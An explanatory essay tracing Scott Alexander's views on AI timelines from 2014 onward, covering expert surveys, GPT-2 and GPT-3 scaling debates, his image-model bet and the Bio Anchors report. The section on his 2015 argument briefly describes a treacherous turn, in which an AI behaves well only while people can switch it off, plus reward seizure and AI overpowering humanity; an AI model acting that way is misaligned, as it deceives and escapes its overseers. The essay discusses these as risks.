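# Scott Alexander's changing views on AI timelines, 2014 to 2025

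## "Eventually": the early posts, 2014 to 2018

Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist who has blogged under that name since 2013, first at Slate Star Codex and from 2021 at Astral Codex Ten. He has no technical background in AI, and in 2015 he told a commenter on Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that his programming skills "could fit in a thimble". People read his AI timelines anyway, partly because he has a large audience among those who build AI or worry about it, and partly because he has left an unusually good record of his views. He explains other people's forecasts as they come out, puts percentages on his own opinions, and later grades them. In 2025 he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group behind it, discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

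An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level. Ideally it gives probabilities across many years, which are usually summarized by the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. The median and the average can differ widely. In a survey that Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, the median answer for human-level AI was 2040 and the average was 2081, because very late guesses raise the average a lot but barely change the median.

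The level of ability a forecast specifies matters as much as the year it gives. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most tasks; in his early posts Alexander mostly wrote "human-level AI". Machines do not overtake people at everything at once, so the date for "most tasks" can be decades earlier than the date for "every task". Alexander's own usage has also changed. In 2023 he wrote that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 "sort of qualifies as an AGI" (the archive page *GPT-4* reproduces the passage). His 2026 definition requires AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and by that standard AGI had not yet arrived.

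### An argument without a date

In May 2015 a commenter challenged Alexander to give the short version of the case for taking AI risk seriously. He set out his answer in *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*, a post on Slate Star Codex. It has five steps:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually build human-level AI.
2. Progress will continue from there and eventually produce AI far above the human level.
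3. Such AI will eventually overpower humanity so thoroughly that our survival depends on whether its goals match ours.
4. Research that people can do now would improve the odds of getting those goals right.
5. Since they can start now, they probably should, and not wait until the need is obvious.

Alexander gave more than 95% to each of the three claims that contain "eventually", and around 50% to each of the two about research. He did not multiply these together, but each claim assumes the ones before it, so his numbers imply a probability of roughly 21% to 25% that all five are true (0.95³ × 0.5² is about 0.21). He thought these odds were plenty, given the stakes. He pointed out that the world had just paid the boxer Floyd Mayweather ten times more for a single fight than anyone had ever spent on AI risk.

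The 95% figure commits Alexander to little, because the opening claim would be true whether human-level AI arrived in 2030 or in 2500. He was open about this. The three claims amount to saying that a trend that keeps going in one direction eventually gets there.

The claim that useful research is possible doesn't depend on a date either. Commenters had objected that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he would have recommended locking up the punch cards. Alexander replied with problems that already looked well defined in 2015. A mind that learns from reward may seize control of its own reward signal. A mind that decides by formal mathematics may give in to any threat or promise, however incredible, if the claimed stakes are large enough (the problem behind Pascal's Wager). A machine that does what people say rather than what they mean might bring about world peace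 by killing everyone. These problems apply to many kinds of minds, so a philosopher can work on them without knowing who will build the machine or when.

Timing matters again in the last step, since waiting would do no harm if human-level AI were five hundred years off. Two of Alexander's reasons against waiting concern an interval rather than an arrival date. One is what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI may behave well for as long as people can switch it off, so tests on weak systems mislead. The other is hard takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in days or months. Alexander argued that a human-level AI with a copy of Wikipedia and a hundred times the processing power would know everything on record and do a day's thinking in fifteen minutes. If it worked on computer science, it may improve its own program and so become better at improving it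 further, a loop called recursive self-improvement.

Both reasons show that the work has to start before human-level AI exists, but not that it has to start in 2015. To argue for starting then, Alexander needed an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, and he used Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040, "25 years" away. He compared that with the 345 years people had already spent on Pascal's Wager without finding a general solution, and with the two months that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI had allowed for teaching computers human language.

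The post also mentions 2075 and 2100, but not as forecasts. The "2075 AI" is part of a caricature that Alexander attributed to critics, in which someone wants to write an artificial conscience in 2015 and load it into a machine sixty years later. He denied that anyone was proposing this. The year may come from the Müller and Bostrom survey, whose respondents on average gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2075. The near-lightspeed spaceships of 2100 are an analogy.

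### Borrowed years

The other posts of the period follow the same pattern. The Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, from earlier in May 2015, gives a long list of eminent people and their predicted dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expected machines to pass human level in the mid-2020s; the roboticist Hans Moravec said 2040; John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, had said between five and five hundred years. Alexander endorsed none of these dates, but he "whole-heartedly" endorsed the sceptics' point that AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence and had no obvious path to it. He said the threat "looms way off in the distance", which is about as close as he came that year to giving a date of his own. He added that if one took the survey seriously, there was a good chance of having to worry within a generation or two, but he warned that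 people who take human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to reply.

He also argued that dates were beside the point. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and Bostrom both had significantly later timelines than the researchers in the survey, but were more worried. According to Alexander, the disagreement between believers and sceptics was about when to start preparing.

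In December 2015, Alexander attacked OpenAI's founding plan to give its AI away to everyone. *Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex, argues at length for hard takeoff but gives no arrival date. His mood had changed, though. After talking to people in the field, he reported that rival teams were moving faster "than anyone expected at this stage".

In September 2016, Alexander posted the *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for beginners, on the forum LessWrong. Asked there whether it was too early to worry, he cited the survey again, saying that AI scientists expected human-level AI "as early as 2040". This is a common slip, since 2040 was the survey's even-odds year, not the early end of its range. The FAQ also contains many years, such as 2050 and 2066, that Alexander made up to show what slow and faster takeoffs would look like. One set is the history of computer Go with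 fifty years added.

### The 2016 survey

Müller and Bostrom's survey predated the deep learning boom, and Alexander had been waiting for a replacement. In 2016, Katja Grace, who ran the forecasting project AI Impacts, and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences and got 352 responses. On average, the respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2062.

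Grace's team also asked by what year someone could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. As a group, the respondents put the chance at 20% by 2037 and 50% by 2139. When Alexander reviewed the survey on Slate Star Codex in June 2017, he noted that this question was basically the same as the other one. The team had included both to see whether wording mattered, and the 50% dates differed by 77 years. Individual respondents differed even more. Several were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

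Alexander's moral was to "be less certain about this kind of thing". He aimed it first at people who kept telling him that no serious researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050, when a few dozen of the experts were sure it would arrive by then. He was just as critical of those few dozen, and wondered what drugs they were on. Accepting his moral also means no longer quoting 2062 as the experts' finding.

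The answers about particular tasks were stranger. Respondents expected AI to win at Angry Birds in three years, write high-school essays in ten and a bestseller in 26, do original mathematics in nearly fifty, and do AI research in 80. Automating all jobs would take 125. What job could outlast AI research by forty years? Alexander suspected that researchers knew every fiddly part of their own work and pictured a novelist's as being good with words. He was puzzled, too, that the dates looked later than Müller and Bostrom's after five years of faster progress than almost anyone had expected. The definitions explained some of it: the older survey had asked for AI that does most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar. He put more weight on the respondents, since Müller and Bostrom had recruited partly at conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI. (He disclosed at the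 end of the review that Grace was his girlfriend.)

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, later scored the experts' short-range forecasts and got a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and the experts did slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. In 2023, after Grace had repeated the survey, Alexander opened *Through a Glass Darkly* with the joke that the AI revolution had surprised everyone except the 352 experts Grace had asked about it.

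### Crossing the human range

Grace's other work unsettled him more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, had long argued that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimp. On this view, if AI reaches mouse level in 2020 and chimp level in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. Alexander had used this argument in the FAQ. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, published on Slate Star Codex in August 2017, he admitted that Grace's data was evidence against it. Chess programs had needed about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs, too, had improved gradually until AlphaGo's leap in 2016. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* frames Grace's question as how the distance between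 people compares with the distance from a mouse to a human.

Alexander considered several explanations. Grace had proposed that harmful mutations spread people's abilities widely, just as breaking random parts makes some machines much worse than others, but he thought this did not explain the mouse. Another possibility was that human brains are so specialised that playing chess on one is like building a calculator out of blocks inside a video game, which would make bad players nearly as bad as possible. But driving uses exactly what brains are built for, and self-driving cars had still stalled between the worst human drivers and the best. A third possibility was that machines are superhuman at some parts of a task and hopeless at others. He thought this was true, but found it odd that the average so often fell within the human range.

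That left the possibility that the human range really is enormous. Here is the scale he proposed, next to the two from his FAQ eleven months earlier. The bottom row uses his assumption from the FAQ that AI gains two points a year.

| | FAQ, rejected | FAQ, preferred | 2017 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat or mouse | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Chimp | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| Average person | 100 | 98 | 100 |
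| Einstein | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Years from village idiot to Einstein | 70 | 5 | 75 |

So he had accepted almost exactly the scale he had dismissed as "loading the dice". He knew his evidence was thin. Brain volume in one sample of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread about as wide as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimp's. He accepted the scale mostly because he could not think of anything else that fitted the chess data.

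If Alexander was right that the range of human intelligence is wide, steady progress would take a long time to cross it in things like common sense and scientific planning. "Human-level AI" would then have no single date, and forecasters would have to specify which human they meant. But if evolution made people so much cleverer than chimps in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a bigger hydrogen bomb only needs more hydrogen. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how wide that range is, but maintains that crossing it took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history.

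### Predictions to 2023

For his blog's fifth anniversary, in February 2018, Alexander wrote "Five More Years". Annual predictions were losing their use because too little changes in a year, he explained in the post, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) carried as an episode; he would grade these on 15 February 2023. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023) had answered the list with rival numbers:

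| By February 2023 | Alexander | Bayesian Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving taxis are open to ordinary people in one US city or more | 80% | 80% |
| The same in five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | 40% |
| Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | 60% |
| Average person can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | 60% |
| AI beats a top human player at StarCraft | 70% | 70% |
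| MIRI still exists | 80% | 90% |
| AI risk feels more / equally / less widely accepted | 50 / 40 / 10% | 60 / 30 / 10% |

Alexander published grades for his predictions in February 2023, and a rival blogger, Bayesian Investor, conceded having done a bit worse overall. Most of the difference in their AI scores came from predictions about self-driving trucks and affordable self-driving cars. Neither arrived, and the squared error on trucks was 0.01 for Alexander and 0.36 for Bayesian Investor. Alexander had also expected no obvious large-scale technological unemployment, while Bayesian Investor had expected a recession that many would blame on machines. Bayesian Investor later admitted being very wrong about the cause of the 2020 unemployment.

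The survey's StarCraft question is harder to judge. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional in 2018, apparently the thirteenth-ranked player on that year's championship circuit. But the verdict depends on whether the AI is allowed to issue commands faster than a person can, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*. Rethink Priorities changed its verdict on the question after publishing.

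None of the seven predictions is about human-level AI or machines that write. The closest Alexander came was a remark that if AI translation became flawless, people would start calling language a formal system that computers can brute-force without understanding. He also gave an 80% chance that he would completely miss the most important trend of the next five years.

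## GPT-2, GPT-3 and the argument that size is enough, 2019 to 2022

In February 2019, a year after Alexander gave himself an 80% chance of missing the most important trend of the next five years, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. Language models were a strong candidate for that trend. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. During training it does this with text that people have already written, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, to give the real next word a higher probability. To write an essay, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages, according to the OpenAI announcement quoted in Interweave Consulting's *GPT-2* (2019).

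OpenAI found that GPT-2 could do a little translation, summarising and question answering, though nobody had trained it for these tasks. It was much worse at them than specialised programs, but it was surprising that it could do them at all. It probably learned them from examples that happen to appear on the web. If a page gives a French sentence and then its English meaning, a program that has picked up some French will predict the English better than one that hasn't.

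Alexander wrote about GPT-2 on two consecutive days. In Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* he argued that brains are prediction machines too: most people fill in "Luke, I am your ___" before they have consciously thought about it. Given a single sentence about Legolas and Gimli attacking some orcs, GPT-2 had brought in Aragorn and Gandalf, staged a battle and finished with inspiring speeches, but it couldn't keep straight whether there was one Ring or two. To Alexander this read like a dream. Maybe, he suggested, this is just what a weak prediction machine produces, and the best AI of 2019 was about as good as a brain running at 5% capacity. (He admitted that he didn't really understand the neuroscience or the machine learning involved.)

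A machine learning researcher then wrote to him that GPT-2 was only a brute-force pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander replied in "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence" (SSC Podcast 2019) that people also blend their experience into a slurry, and "the difference is how finely we blend it". He used plagiarism as an example. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence word for word, a more careful one swaps some words, and a still more careful one rebuilds the sentence. Someone who changes everything except the underlying idea has understood the idea, and nobody calls that plagiarism.

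Alexander's argument depends on GPT-2's mistakes coming from too little power rather than the wrong design. Interweave Consulting thought the design was wrong, because brains have distinct parts that probably do different kinds of processing. It also argued that a writer needs interests, which GPT-2 lacked, to produce text that intervenes in human affairs. This second objection has held up poorly, since companies have trained GPT-2's descendants to carry out long tasks without changing the basic architecture much. But it was reasonable in 2019, and Alexander had no experiment that could settle the disagreement.

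In 2015 Alexander had agreed with the sceptics that AI had no obvious path to human level. He could now describe a possible one, which was to take a program that predicts and make it bigger. He did not say what year human-level AI would arrive.

### Chess as a kind of text

If GPT-2 was a general pattern-learner that happened to work with text, it should be able to learn anything people can write down. In December 2019 Alexander asked Gwern Branwen, a writer who had already got GPT-2 to produce poems and folk songs, whether it could play chess. Millions of chess games are recorded as text, in strings of moves such as "e2e4". Branwen's collaborator Shawn Presser trained GPT-2 on games in this form and had it playing within a week. Alexander described his own match against it in *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, published on Slate Star Codex in January 2020.

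Alexander won on move 26, and neither side played well. His amateurish moves happened to resemble a standard opening, the Indian Game, and GPT-2 gave the standard response, which would have been fine in a real Indian Game but here let him take its queen. GPT-2 did capture one of his rooks, despite having no built-in notion of a board or even of two-dimensional space.

A commenter made the fair point that GPT-2's skill was not hard to explain, since it had trained on more chess games than any person will ever see. The game shows that one design can learn very different subjects, but not that chess emerges by itself from reading the web. Branwen also saw an obvious handicap, which was that the program had to reconstruct the position from the list of moves every time. Alexander asked in his post how impressed people should be, and answered that he still didn't know. He might have been more impressed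 by 2023, when the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote about an OpenAI model that was built to write English but played chess at roughly the level of skilled humans.

### A hundred times bigger

OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2 according to Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis*, but it still trained by predicting the next word. Making AI more capable by training larger models with more computing power and data is known as scaling. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) recounts that before the 2020s most researchers were looking for better architectures instead.

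In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, as long as data and computing power don't run short. Since 117^−0.076 is about 0.70, a model 117 times bigger should have roughly 30% less error. Cutting the error by another 30% would take another 117-fold increase. But the formula only covers average error at guessing words, so it can't be used to predict which skills a model with 30% less error will have.

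Alexander took arithmetic as an example. In OpenAI's tests, a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got only about half of two-digit additions right. The full version got nearly all of them right, along with about 80% of three-digit additions. It can't just have memorized the answers, because OpenAI searched the training data and found fewer than 1% of its three-digit test problems there. But the full version got only about one in ten five-digit additions right, while a child who understands carrying can add five-digit numbers too. So the larger model had learned something that the smaller one mostly lacked, but it wasn't yet the ordinary rule for addition.

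In *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2020), Alexander disclaimed expertise and summarized questions that other people were asking, above all Branwen and a blogger called nostalgebraist, who drew different lessons from GPT-3. Branwen took it as support for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that large enough networks with enough data will become generally intelligent without any fundamental new invention. He also thought AI researchers' forecasts, which Alexander had relied on from 2015 to 2017, were worthless because the researchers had no model of how progress happens and learned nothing from their failed predictions.

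Nostalgebraist set out the opposing case in *larger language models may disappoint you*. A perfect predictor of text may well have to be intelligent in principle, but that doesn't show how close to perfect a model must get, or whether any affordable increase in size would get it there. Asked why the next upgrade should make models much smarter, enthusiasts mostly answer that the last one did, which is a pretty striking data point but only one. A person could accept everything Alexander said about brains and prediction and still expect the next hundredfold increase to disappoint.

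According to Vitor, a reader who comments on Alexander's blog, Alexander made a dated forecast in the comments on the GPT-3 post, predicting models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022. That would have been about 570 times the size of GPT-3. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of spring 2022, had 540 billion parameters, so the forecast was too high by a factor of nearly 200. Alexander was forecasting model size rather than AGI, but anyone who had used his forecast to estimate when AGI would arrive would have got a date that was far too early, at least if size was what counted.

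### Gary Marcus and the missing model of the world

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had objected to this argument from early on. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, he allowed that GPT-2 worked remarkably well in many ways, then listed easy problems it got wrong. One problem stated that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, and GPT-2 had to complete the thought.

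In June 2022, in "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", Alexander described what he saw as a cycle. A new AI does something amazing. Somebody, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at a trivial task and concludes that the task requires real intelligence. Then a bigger model comes out and gets it right. GPT-3 had fixed most of the failures on Marcus's list for GPT-2, and Alexander expected the next model to fix most of the rest.

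In the reply that SSC Podcast (2022) quotes, Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he saw no reason to think they had acquired the "cognitive models of the world" that the old ones lacked. He thought they could match more patterns because they had been trained on more examples of how people string words together, and he and his collaborator Ernest Davis could still easily make them fail. He later added that once an example is public, companies can train on it, so success on old examples is poor evidence of general ability. This is his best argument. If critics can always find new failures of the same kind, fixing the known ones may leave the underlying weakness in place.

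In "Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling", Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63% (Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, *Gary Marcus*). He argued that five-year-olds aren't missing a part of the brain that adults have but do the same things less well, so a poor score can't by itself show that a capacity is absent. He also pointed to lemurs, which were bad at reasoning for millions of years until something built along similar lines "scaled up a bit and took over the world" (archive page *GPT-4*). He added that even if the models don't think as people do, that would be little comfort to the victims of one that conquered the world by matching patterns from the lives of Alexander the Great and Caesar.

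The lemur argument is weaker than it looks, because evolution had tens of millions of years to change the brain's wiring as well as its size, and only one lineage of primates ended up doing science. But it does show that bad reasoning today doesn't guarantee bad reasoning in the future, which is all Alexander needed it to show.

Alexander then gave a 40% chance that people could reach full AGI without any paradigm shift, and Marcus gave 10%. For reaching it without some kind of explicit symbol manipulation, which Marcus thinks neural networks lack, they gave 66% and 20% respectively. So even when he was defending scaling most strongly, Alexander thought it more likely than not that AGI would require a paradigm shift. Neither attached a year to these estimates.

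### The bet

At the same time, Alexander was arguing about DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model released in April 2022 that turned written descriptions into images. He had tried to use it to design stained glass, and it produced the right objects but mixed up how they went together. He guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of this, and expected the problem to be solved "with a few months of future research". Marcus called the problem compositionality, meaning that the sense of a phrase depends on how its parts combine, and said there would be no AGI until it was solved. Vitor thought that truly solving it was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet.

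Astral Codex Ten scene wiki preserves the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image model they could get access to, with Alexander choosing which:

1. a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
2. a factory scene in oils, in which a man looks at a cat in a top hat
3. digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
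4. a 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
5. pixel art of a farmer holding a red basketball in a cathedral

The model would make ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten was right in every particular. DALL-E 2 failed all five. (It came close with the farmer, but put him in front of the cathedral.)

To meet this condition, a model had to be accurate but not reliable. If it drew each scene correctly only one time in ten, it would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one success in ten tries at each prompt, and so about a 77% chance of winning the bet for Alexander.

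In September 2022 he published "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months". He had begged for someone to run his prompts on Google's unreleased models, and a Google employee got permission to run them on Imagen. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Readers objected that some details were still wrong, and when the data-labelling company Surge AI asked its human raters, they agreed with the readers. Marcus objected that five examples were too few to support much confidence, and suggested that Google had "snookered" Alexander. Alexander firmly defended Google but granted that Marcus had a point about the five examples. He said he had claimed only "some evidence" that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough for gains in compositionality, and he went back to waiting for the bet's 2025 deadline.

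OpenAI's GPT-4o could meet the terms of the bet by 8 July 2025, when Alexander declared victory in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). He took the result as evidence against the view that AI is a "stochastic parrot", which repeats without understanding, and argued that matching patterns deeply enough is a form of understanding. Image models still struggled with very complicated prompts. He compared this to the limits of human working memory and suggested that the next improvements might come from better agency and planning, which is quite different from saying that size is enough.

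Marcus complained in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander had responded to "a rando" and made it sound like an answer to everything Marcus had raised. He wrote that his own main claim in 2022 was that scaling up training data alone would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. Another commenter tried some of Marcus's image challenges. GPT-4o could draw a horse riding a cowboy, but it failed when asked for a left-handed writer with a watch showing 3:20. It tends to set watches to 10:10. When the commenter asked for a diagram of the watch in code instead, the hands were wrong again, though not at 10:10, and Anthropic's Claude got the diagram almost perfect. The mistake in the image therefore looks more like a problem with drawing than with comprehension.

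Vitor lost fairly. Within three years, AI had solved a supposedly AI-complete problem, at least to the standard they had agreed on, though Alexander had first expected it to take months. But the win doesn't show that size alone was the cause. GPT-4o generates images by a different method from DALL-E 2, inside a model that also handles conversation. "Normal progress" therefore contributed to the result, and the bet gave no way of telling how much.

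Winning the bet also doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive. Vitor had claimed that only a human-level AI could draw the five scenes. If that were true, drawing them would have meant that human-level AI had arrived, but Alexander won by showing that the scenes didn't require it. To predict a date from scaling, a forecaster needs to know how much more scaling AGI requires and how fast people will pay for it. Ajeya Cotra had tried to estimate the first in 2020 by comparison with brains. Even people who believed in scaling got the second wrong. Gwern, who saw what GPT-3 implied earlier than almost anyone, thought it was unlikely to change many organisations' research plans, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

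## Averaging other people's forecasts, 2022 to 2023

Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that probably supplied most of the money in AI safety, when it asked her to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her 2020 report, which most people call Bio Anchors, gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, which would probably take AI about as smart as people. Alexander explained the report in a February 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, *Biological Anchors*, and said how far he agreed with it. Until then he had quoted other people's dates without adopting them, so this post is the first from which we can tell roughly what he believed.

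### Where two curves cross

Cotra compared the computing power needed to train transformative AI with the computing power somebody could afford. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets raise the amount people can buy. Her forecast is the year when the two amounts meet.

Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a brain does between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. (A brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing counts as roughly one operation.) She guessed that AI would be about ten times less efficient than nature, so a program as capable as a person would need 10¹⁶ operations per second. A Japanese supercomputer could already do ten times that. But training a model takes far more computing than running it, and nobody had a machine that could train one this big.

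Such a program would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, thousands of times as many as GPT-3. How much training it needs depends on how long each attempt takes to show whether it succeeded. A gambler at a slot machine knows in a second, but someone who starts a company may not know for ten years. Cotra couldn't say which was closer to what human-level AI requires, so she made separate estimates for waits of minutes, hours and years. She added three more estimates based on quantities found in nature instead.

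| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| All the computing a brain does while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All the computing animals did during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

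Alexander's listed weights add up to 90%. The highest estimate is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, and some are very odd. The evolutionary estimate assumes that every animal was a nematode worm, because other animals add almost nothing to the total. The childhood estimate is barely more computation than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so if it were right, OpenAI should have reached human-level AI by accident on the way to GPT-4.

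In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ of them would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more money than exists. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. Together these trends would cut the cost about 250-fold per decade. She also expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and budgets to double every two years after that, up to about 1% of a country's GDP.

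Cotra published her model as a spreadsheet, and Alexander put in numbers he found more believable. He gave more weight to the childhood estimate and less to the genome. He cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%, and assumed computing prices would halve every 3.5 years, all of which make the forecast later. He also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every 1.5 years, which makes it earlier. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, which he thought was a small change for so many edits.

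He was more nervous about how well the forecasts agreed. Cotra's inputs were mostly guesses, yet four of her six methods gave dates within twenty years of 2050, about the same as everyone else's forecasts. Alexander imagined a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space, and so predicts spaceships for the year when ships become as big as the Moon. With a bit of fudging, he got this method to give exactly 2052. Cotra answered that people can make up for ignorance with computing power. Someone with no idea how to build a mind could in principle rerun evolution until one appeared. Learning how to build minds just reduces the computing power needed, and her figure for algorithmic progress already covers that.

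### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky had attacked the report in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long imaginary dialogue between himself and other forecasters. It opens with Hans Moravec, who in Yudkowsky's telling predicted in 1988 that AI would match people around 2010, because computers would then match the brain's processing power. The computers arrived on schedule, in 2008, and the AI did not. (Readers who checked Moravec's book objected that only the hardware was due by 2010, and that he expected machines to equal people nearer 2030.)

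Cotra could reply that Moravec had forgotten about training, but Yudkowsky objected to any forecast based on comparing a brain's computation with a computer's. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that comparing computation is just as useless, and only seems better because people know how brains and chips use energy, but not how brains use computation or how the first AGI would.

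Yudkowsky's other main objection was that AI advances through new methods, and their effect isn't like a steady fall in the computing power that old methods need. If algorithms had only become about fifty times more efficient since 2006, someone with 2006 methods and fifty times the computing power should be able to reproduce anything AI did in 2021. That seems clearly false. In 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, and adding computing power didn't help much. Yudkowsky expected the builders of AGI to use a method that Cotra hadn't imagined, so her figures might not apply to it at all.

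He also pointed to Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that people always predict human-level AI is about thirty years away. Cotra's forecast, made in 2020, was 2052.

None of this explains why Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date was too late. If comparisons with biology are worthless, that alone doesn't show whether a date based on them is too early or too late. He admitted that this criticism was partly fair. He said that Bio Anchors showed almost nothing about timing, and that he separately expected AGI to come sooner. He argued that researchers look for the cheapest way to reach a goal and knowledge accumulates, so the cost of the best available method should keep falling. He refused to name a year, but conceded that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050".

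### The replies

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, answered that it made sense to build a forecast around computing power because it had grown by many factors of ten over the history of AI, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. New methods also depend on computing power, since they tend to appear once researchers have enough of it to try them.

The best evidence came from chess, and it supported both sides. Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with the report, compared the program that won the 1995 world computer championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power. Modern hardware would have made the winner's computing more than 1,000 times cheaper, so by this measure hardware mattered more. But no realistic amount of hardware would make the 1995 program play as well as those of 2015, and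 by that measure software mattered far more. Since existing programs can't achieve AGI, the second comparison seems more relevant, and it favours Yudkowsky.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra had never assumed that AGI would come from existing methods. She had argued that by the time somebody can afford an expensive route to AGI, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. Her estimate is therefore a rough upper limit. Karnofsky added that he would also have been willing to study power consumption if AI had kept improving as its consumption approached the brain's.

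This is a good defence of the method, though it supports the 2052 estimate less well. Cotra agreed that reasoning from an upper limit suggested earlier dates. She still treated her result as a central estimate because other considerations, including a general burden of proof on claims of this kind, favoured later dates. She and Yudkowsky therefore partly agreed about the direction of the error but disagreed about how much to correct for it.

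Karnofsky thought Platt's Law fitted badly. His own median was about 2060, forty years out, while some people who had used the report had medians of fifteen years or less. The forecaster Matthew Barnett had plotted past predictions against the law, and their trend line didn't follow it closely. When he dropped predictions later than 2100, the fit improved, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Alexander couldn't decide what to make of this. The predicted date had receded by roughly a year per year since 1960, but this pattern was much less obvious after 1980.

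### "The average thing I already believed"

Alexander said the strongest influences on him were Shulman's idea that methods are discovered once the computing power is available, and Christiano's table comparing natural things with artificial ones. The table suggested that the natural ones usually perform better, by a few orders of magnitude at most. It made Cotra's comparison with the brain feel "less mystical" to him, and he concluded that her report should change his views by more than literally zero.

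Before reading Cotra's report, Alexander had relied on Grace's expert survey and on Metaculus, a website that scores thousands of people on their forecasts, with small adjustments towards individuals he trusted. He put Metaculus in the 2040s, Cotra in the 2050s and Grace's experts in the 2060s, so the report was "basically just the average thing I already believed". That average is the nearest he came to giving a date in 2022, although earlier in the same post he had given Metaculus's median as 2052. He did not adopt the 2065 from his spreadsheet. He didn't move towards Yudkowsky either, because he saw Yudkowsky's forecast as a black box with "EARLY" written on it and had no way to include that in an average.

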